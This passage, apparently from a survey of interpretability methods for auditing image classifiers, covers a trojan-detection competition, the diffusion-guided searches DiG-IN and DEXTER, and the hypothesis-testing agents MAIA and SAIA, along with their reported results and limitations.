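| RFLA-Gen2 | Retrains an image generator to produce patches | 1 (new record) | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Optimises a patch, describes it in words and redraws it with a diffusion model | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Measures how sensitive the class is to words from a long list | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Optimises pixels to activate the class unit | 4 | 3 of 4 |
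| SNAFUE | Searches natural patches | not ranked | 1 of 4 |

The entrants did much better on the secret triggers than the survey results might suggest. They could study the network for months and use their own judgement, while people in the survey saw only ten images or captions. The secret triggers were also all objects rather than styles.

Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the faulty network with a clean one. TextCAVs turns a word into a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity $h$, using CLIP's encoding of the word, and measures how quickly the class score $z_c$ changes in that direction:

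$$s_c(v) = \nabla_h z_c \cdot v$$

It then lists the words for which this sensitivity is highest relative to a normal ImageNet network. If "carrot" affects the "drum" score in the faulty network but not in the normal one, it is probably a trigger. Someone auditing an ordinary classifier often has no clean copy to compare it with, and comparing two copies trained on the same biased photographs would not reveal the faults they share.

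Prototype Generation found that maximising the class score tended to bring out the class's normal features and hide the trigger, which is why the comparison helps. The problem was still visible after the developers changed the objective and rewarded variety among the images. The style triggers were still hard to find, perhaps because current methods cannot visualise them or because people don't recognise a style when they see it.

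### Searches guided by image generators

Faults that nobody planted are a harder test. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, look for them by making two classifiers disagree. DiG-IN adjusts a diffusion model's starting noise and its encoded text prompt to maximise

$$p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the two classifiers, $x$ is the picture and $y$ is a class. Features that both networks associate with the class contribute little to this difference, so the search favours what only the first one accepts.

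Augustin and colleagues compared a classifier built from CLIP with one trained on ImageNet. In synthetic pictures, CLIP labelled a waffle as "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon" and a stone bridge as "steel arch bridge". The researchers found real pictures of the same kinds in a large collection, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. It also misclassified 14% of ImageNet's test photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. The photographs are much stronger evidence than the synthetic pictures alone, because they rule out the possibility that only some oddity of the generator caused the mistakes. But these are selected examples, so they don't show how often the search finds a fault when there is one.

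*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches over words instead. The method fills the blanks in a prompt, uses a diffusion model to generate an image from it, and adjusts the words to raise the probability of the class. The researchers generated 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class. For some of these classes the classifier relies on features of the object itself, and for the rest it relies on spurious features such as the background.

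| Prompt | Object features | Spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.4% | 43.1% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 78.5% | 41.2% |
| DiffExplainer, an earlier search | 47.7% | 33.2% |
| DEXTER | 87.9% | 63.0% |

For object features, the search was hardly better than typing the class name. It helped with spurious features, as we would expect if the classifier responds to something the name doesn't mention. But the rates varied widely between classes, and each group had only 15 classes. *Diffexplainer* (2024) points out that when a feature is spurious, the picture doesn't have to contain the object. A person can easily judge a picture that the network labels "dog sled" when it has no sled in it.

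Carnemolla and colleagues also used the discovered words to train a better classifier on a collection of faces in which few of the people with blond hair are men. An ordinary classifier was right only 47.7% of the time on its worst group. They used the words to pick out neglected groups of images and trained a new classifier to do well on them, which raised the figure to 91.3%, compared with 90.0% for training with the true group labels. This is good evidence that the words described a real weakness, though that weakness is easy to name.

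### Agents that form and test hypotheses

A person who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can compare its scores on pictures with and without snow. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, which automates this work. MAIA is a language model that can also read images (GPT-4V in the original version) and writes short programs to run experiments. It can retrieve the 15 photographs that most activate a unit, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and record the unit's response. It then revises its hypothesis and experiments again until it reaches a conclusion.

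To check MAIA against known answers, the researchers built 85 artificial units out of an object detector, each responding to a described concept such as "stripes". People who knew the right answer preferred MAIA's description 73% of the time over that of MILAN, a model that uses only strongly activating images, and 53% of the time over a human expert's. An earlier agent from the same laboratory failed to describe almost half of a set of test functions accurately, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*.

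A second test used an image classifier's accuracy, rather than people's opinions of MAIA's descriptions, to measure whether MAIA's conclusions were useful. The classifier had learned to recognise four dog breeds from pictures that usually showed each breed against its own background, and it was tested on pictures with the backgrounds switched. MAIA examined 50 units in the last layer and selected 22 that it classified as responding to a breed regardless of background. Using only those units raised accuracy from 73.1% to 83.7%, compared with 70.5% for 22 random units and 75.7% for 22 chosen by a standard statistical method.

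Rott Shaham and colleagues also had MAIA look for biases in the class outputs of a ResNet-152, but only as a demonstration. They report that MAIA still needs supervision because it sometimes favours its first idea or draws conclusions from a few images. Its tools also fail. For example, if the image editor leaves in a bow tie that MAIA asked it to remove, the score will stay high and MAIA may wrongly conclude that the bow tie doesn't matter. Later work has used MAIA mainly to name concepts inside networks, as *AnyBottle* (2026) does with up to 25 rounds of experiments.

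*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) added a check on the agent's conclusion. For example, the agent, SAIA, might first conclude that a classifier scores teddy bears higher in educational settings. A separate language model then writes prompts for teddy bears with and without such a setting, an image generator draws them, and the classifier scores the pictures. If the two groups' scores are too close, SAIA looks for a better explanation. It can repeat this up to ten times but usually stops after two to four rounds.

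Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 recognition systems built to give lower scores when a chosen attribute is missing, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach. When the attribute strongly affected scores, a language model given the right answer chose SAIA's description over each of three alternatives about 60% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no difference.

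SAIA had a clearer lead in predicting which generated pictures would score high, though it revises its conclusions using almost the same measure. The revision itself seems to help, because SAIA also did better than an alternative that ran ten agents like MAIA and kept the conclusion that did best on this measure.

SAIA had trouble with systems that accept either of two cues. It found both cues in 80% of cases for five systems that needed both, such as a wooden bench and a beach, but in only 20% for five systems that needed just one. An agent like MAIA never found both cues in either group. Li and colleagues think SAIA stops once it has found one cue. If it concludes that a detector responds more strongly to wooden benches, and none of its test pictures of metal benches shows a beach, its check will confirm that conclusion. Redundant evidence therefore causes trouble for SAIA, as it did for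 occlusion maps of the two banks of snow. A search that continues after finding one cue, as the beam search over image regions did, would be more likely to find the second.

On real networks, SAIA reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. The scores of newly generated pictures agreed with these descriptions. But the generator may also draw less typical teachers when the prompt leaves out the classroom, which would lower the score even if CLIP ignored the background. Editing only the background of real photographs of teachers would show whether the classroom itself affects the score.
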